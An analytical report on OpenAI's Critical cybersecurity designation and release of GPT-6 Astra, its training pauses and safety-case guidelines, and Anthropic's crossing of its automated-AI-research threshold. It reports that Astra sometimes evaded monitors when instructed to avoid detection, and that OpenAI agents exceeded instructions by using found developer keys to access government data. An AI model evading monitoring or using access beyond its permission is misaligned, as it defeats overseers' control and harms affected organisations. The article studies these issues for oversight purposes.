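- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

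OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra met, but its description most closely matches the first. OpenAI says Astra can discover unknown flaws and build attacks on them "across many well-protected systems" without a human directing the individual steps.

OpenAI published three main pieces of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. That result is weak evidence that Astra can find new flaws, and the company was also concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training.

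OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model that OpenAI rates High, and produced far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI was disclosing them to the software's maintainers when it published the results.

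The strongest evidence came from assessments led by experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. In a well-protected operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These results support the first condition, but they cover only a few pieces of software, and the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI must have extrapolated or relied on results it did not describe in the post. Its framework allows this, because the company decides by overall judgement. The designation brought delays and stricter duties, which gave OpenAI a reason not to exaggerate, but it also advertised the new model's capabilities.

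### The release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme received it first. Axios reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". Initially, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, as OpenAI had announced.

For everyone else, OpenAI relied on refusals, classifiers and monitoring. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. It also monitors the model itself for unauthorised actions whenever a customer uses it with tools. If the monitor stops a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a developer's task running through OpenAI's programming interface ends.

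OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also acknowledged a drawback for security, since the limits would prevent some businesses and agencies from using Astra to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that without safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

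OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the company's monitors sometimes missed what the model was doing. Without that instruction, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

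OpenAI concludes that good alignment is the main protection and monitoring an additional layer. That is a reasonable defence for ordinary use, but fewer flags are weaker evidence if the model is also harder to monitor. If a High or Critical model is found able to undermine safeguards, the framework requires OpenAI's case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. The safety overview describes OpenAI's concern and its continuing research, but does not explain how the company met this requirement.

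### The second pause and the guidelines on safety cases

Three weeks after the release, OpenAI stopped training again. On 25 September it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to access Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

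Hours later the company paused training of its latest models, Condon reported. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again.

This pause shows that OpenAI no longer considered its existing safeguards sufficient to continue, less than a month after restarting its large run. It does not prove that the August safeguards failed, because the incidents dated from the summer and may have happened before those safeguards were introduced. Like the August pauses, this one depended on the company's own confidence, and its stated condition was even less specific.

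On 28 September OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. It calls a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models hard to predict. For now it proposes structured documentation covering alignment training, isolation and monitoring.

The guidelines would change how OpenAI decides whether to continue a run. According to 卜, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and the head or a vice president of research, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews.

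The Preparedness Framework gives its internal reviewers no such veto. The chief executive or a designated person can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but the board can reverse that decision. Although the guidelines do not amend the framework and name only OpenAI staff as reviewers, they would make it harder to continue a run against the advice of the head of safety.

### Did a Critical standard exist in time?

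When OpenAI issued its first notice, its published framework contained no Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not published the update.

OpenAI appears to have written the standard during August. On 7 August it listed types of controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the model weights. By 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for research. On 1 September it said the safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra for the attacks that make it Critical, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

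This may satisfy the wording of the framework, which requires OpenAI to have "specified" adequate safeguards and controls but not to publish them. However, the published descriptions are too general for an outsider to check. They give no minimum score for refusals or maximum rate of missed alerts. OpenAI has not published a document that it calls its Critical standard, though it may have a more detailed standard internally.

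In a post on 1 September, OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk "for release". The framework also requires safeguards to meet this standard during development. OpenAI describes measures to protect development in both the post and the safety overview, but does not state in either that they meet the standard.

### Was development halted or only slowed?

OpenAI slowed Astra's development without halting all of it. Whether this broke the framework's rule depends mainly on when the rule began to apply.

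If the provision applied from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the company probably did not comply fully at first. It was still defining its requirements when it paused the work that fell short of its new controls but let other Astra training continue. One could argue that the controls OpenAI listed that day were already a sufficient specification, or that small training runs for testing safeguards are not "further development", since the framework defines neither term.

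If the rule applied only from 1 September, OpenAI may never have had to halt anything. By then it had written its new requirements, and it had restarted the large run four days earlier. The text partly supports this reading, because it ties the halt to the Critical capability itself and requires only "additional safeguards" for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. But this reading makes the rule easy to avoid, because a company could keep a model in the "cannot rule out" category until its safeguards were ready and then declare it Critical without stopping work.

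There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the designation for this reason. It published its suspicion within a day, paused work before the narrower reading required it to, and ran further tests in the meantime. But under Anthropic's older policy, doubt alone would have triggered the required safeguards, so the date of the final designation would have mattered much less.

Outside reactions to the pause were mixed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, called it a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI seemed to be pausing only some of its training, and for only two weeks. This is correct for the two-week pause but leaves out the longer hold on the largest run. Another commenter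 brought up the company's finances. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that the company would act alone in the meantime.

### Who decided, and who was told?

In its four posts on Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI attributes every decision to "we" and never mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The posts therefore don't show whether the advisory group recommended the restart and the release, whether anyone dissented, or whether the committee reviewed either decision.

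This matters more because several of OpenAI's safety leaders left around this time, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Freedman argued that more researchers would have left without the pause.

The Financial Times also reported in August that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts may describe much the same arrangement, and neither shows whether the people who assessed Astra had less independence than before.

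OpenAI followed its public warning of 7 August with two press briefings and, on the day of release, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It had promised in 2025 to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. The system card includes evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The institute also examined how well the model could be monitored.

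Outsiders cannot tell whether US officials heard about Astra before everyone else, or whether they could have delayed its release. OpenAI said on 7 August that it "will work with" relevant agencies on testing. It also had to go through a voluntary federal review, but Axios reported that its details were not public.

The incidents on government websites took longer to become public. They happened during the summer, and OpenAI disclosed them in late September, although it had also warned the agencies involved. 卜 reports that, under the new guidelines, OpenAI should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once an investigation ends.

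### Rewriting the framework while applying it

OpenAI was planning to replace its framework while using it to classify and release Astra. In a post on 18 August, the company said only that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios reported the same day that OpenAI was already rewriting it.

There is no sign that OpenAI loosened the rule that was holding up its most valuable model, though a rewrite at this point could have allowed it to. The definition of Critical in its August and September posts is essentially the one from April 2025, and the designation post links to that version. OpenAI also kept the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release.

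Because OpenAI had not finished rewriting its framework, it had to add the missing Critical safeguards through blog posts and internal requirements, which did not amend the framework. The order to halt development therefore remained in force, with no published standard for lifting it.

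## Anthropic and the threshold for automated AI research

OpenAI had test results for a particular model when it declared Astra Critical. Anthropic relied largely on a forecast when it declared, in a securities filing ten weeks later, that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. Its policy treats such research as dangerous because it could speed up progress so much that all the other dangerous capabilities arrive in quick succession. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop when it crosses this threshold, but the company delayed training its next model three weeks after the filing.

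### Two ways to cross the threshold

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
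- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, the computing power used in training grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together give a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two years at that pace give 9 × 9, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year rather than 18-fold.

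This is a demanding test if the extra progress has to come from better research. If computing power still grows 3-fold a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year, which is three normal years of improvement. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms, they would become 9 times as efficient, and the total gain from computing power and algorithms would be 27-fold, or one and a half times the baseline rate. Anthropic also notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

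### The changes of April and July 2026

Version 3.0, from February 2026, defined the doubling as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either faster progress in capabilities or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant faster progress. On its policy page, Anthropic said the edit did not significantly change the substance, although the policy's change log mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

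The July amendment addressed whether AI would meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in research. Suppose the easy discoveries have run out, so that progress would fall to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools restore it. AI has then doubled the rate of progress without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI and keep progress steady. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI in an accelerating loop. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

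The reasoning is sound, but the amendment ruled out one way of crossing the threshold just as Anthropic was getting close to it. The amendment took effect on 8 July, and the next Risk Report's findings on automated research apply to a date one week later.

### The August Risk Report

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for automating entry-level research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for its most capable models.

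In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

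By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but as yet only "by less than a factor of 2", according to the Risk Report as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but it believed its models had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

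METR reviewed this section too, with access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It also found that the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the private version's figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

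"Less than a factor of 2" is accurate for 1.97, but readers would be unlikely to guess from it that the company was almost at its threshold. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report, and thought it should at least request one next time. METR's review partly made up for the lack of that external review on automated research.

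### METR's estimate

METR published its main study on 5 November, the same day as its review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

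METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

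The table converts these rates into the terms of the policy's example. The conversion is indirect because a benchmark index does not measure effective scale-up itself.

| Estimate | Rate compared with baseline | Yearly progress if the baseline is 9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| METR, Anthropic, low end of interval | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| METR, Anthropic, main measurement | 1.9 | 65-fold |
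| METR, from Anthropic's private August figures | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| The threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| METR, Anthropic, high end of interval | 2.8 | 470-fold |

The interval extends well to both sides of the threshold, so these measurements alone cannot settle whether Anthropic had crossed it.

The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If that is right and progress has doubled, progress without AI would now be running at 1.2 times the historical rate, so meeting this requirement would take 2.4 times the historical rate. Anthropic would have met the requirement to double its past rate, but not this one.

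Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity. She summarises the test as a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR's central estimate roughly meets that standard, so the disagreement is partly about how to read the policy.

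Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could help every developer do so. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for the study to go ahead. The post credits Anthropic for allowing the study and suggests that Congress should demand to see the full version.

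### The filing of 10 November

Anthropic disclosed the crossing in documents for its planned stock market listing. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| 2 November | It had in fact failed to do so in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
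| 10 November | It had met the threshold. |

Anthropic based the November finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mythos 5.2 also did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

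The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations. This is an advantage because a company that waits for benchmark scores to show an acceleration may act too late. Anthropic declared the threshold met early rather than use the word "expect" as a reason to wait.

A forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

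### What the crossing requires

At this threshold Anthropic plans to do five things:

- complete significant "moonshot" research projects, which look for unconventional ways to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers;
- reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude;
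- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings and by testing whether its own audits can be fooled;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together;
- report on all of this in its Risk Reports, subject to external review.

The policy sets no deadline for any of these, and Anthropic does not have to finish any of them before it trains or uses another model.

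Anthropic's plan mostly describes activities, whereas its recommendations for the industry describe results, which probably include security at about RAND's level 4. Anthropic also warns that, at this stage, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind a company's safety assessment and may be good at deception, so developers should consider the possibility that the models have manipulated key evidence. Anthropic's plan includes research towards level 4 security and checks on its audits, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching the recommended standard.

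Version 2.2 was stricter about when safeguards had to be in place. It required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case on misalignment at its entry-level research threshold, and ASL-4 safeguards for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It also treated uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards, so Anthropic's admission that the assessment of Mythos 5.2 was uncertain could have been enough to trigger them. The admission has no such effect under version 3.4.

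In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met without identifying a model that had crossed it. Version 3.4 attaches some duties, including the strictest rule on external review, to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that those duties have not yet begun, even though its plan for the threshold applies.

### How much of the plan was ready

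By the time of the filing, Anthropic had met its goal for finding jailbreaks. It compared an automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September 2026. The policy refers to the company's deployment safeguards in general, so this goal covers only part of the plan.

Anthropic had started the moonshot projects but not completed them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it marked the goal of launching them as achieved on 2 April 2026, after selecting two projects and starting work. It then set more detailed goals for the projects. The policy calls for Anthropic to "resource and complete" such projects, so launching them is not enough to satisfy it.

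Progress on the other measures is harder to judge because the policy doesn't define when logs are comprehensive enough or an alignment assessment is systematic enough. In April, Anthropic also finished principles on data retention, which may help with logging but do not provide full visibility.

Anthropic therefore crossed the threshold with at least part of its own plan unfinished. That is an interim period in the sense used here, although version 3.4 has no rules for one.

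### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing the development of AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as the second part of a September essay that called for a slowdown. It included three measures that bear on the interim period:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
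- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its protections against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's passage on the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It would use the extra weeks mainly to better protect the model weights and improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. In the passage, he doesn't mention the threshold or say how anyone will know whether Anthropic has reached the higher standard.

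In a comment on that post, the user RogerDearnaley pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

Amodei presents these measures as first steps towards a framework on the pace of development, and hopes to formalise them over time. The framework would be legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, whereas Version 3.4 requires no assessment before training. The government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

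### Did the policy require any of this?

Version 3.4 requires none of the three measures. It has no waiting period for research use and no rule that stops general release when safeguards fall short. Where no scenario in Appendix A requires a delay, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider pausing", which allows it to consider a pause and decide against it.

The two scenarios that require delay depend on competitors, and probably neither applied. Anthropic might meet the first condition for being in the lead, because it apparently expects to develop a highly capable model soon, but it would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Amodei's essay suggests the opposite, describing the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. The other scenario assumes strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have such a model can contain the risk. Anthropic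 would have found that hard to show, because OpenAI had paused training in September until it had additional safeguards.

The delay resembles the pause in training that version 2.2 would have required if security was inadequate, which would have lasted until security improved. But Anthropic now chooses the standard, decides when it has met that standard and can end the delay at any time without breaking its policy.

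It also conflicts somewhat with one of the company's reasons for rewriting that policy, that a careful developer gains little by pausing alone. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted the first version of the filing as showing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic slowed down alone, though only briefly. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. His essay adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

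### What the delay achieves

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median effect of two to three days from the group's model, or about 5–7% of the delay, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

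The figure is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving algorithms and preparing experiments while the pretraining run is delayed, and the run may then benefit from that work.

This is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI, but Anthropic's main stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If better controls are in place by January, they will protect the new model's weights from the start of training, which could be worth far more than three days. Otherwise, the delay will have achieved little unless Anthropic extends it, as the words "at least" allow.

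The forecasters expect more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, they estimate it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation, the estimates rise to about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. The 14-day wait also gives Anthropic time to examine a model before it can influence its successors, which version 3.4 does not guarantee.

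Lifland supports these steps but considers them far too small. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because it thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. It also doubts Amodei's plan to block models that reach capability thresholds without matching safeguards, and would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Such a cap would not require anyone to judge whether progress was 1.97 or 2 times as fast as before.
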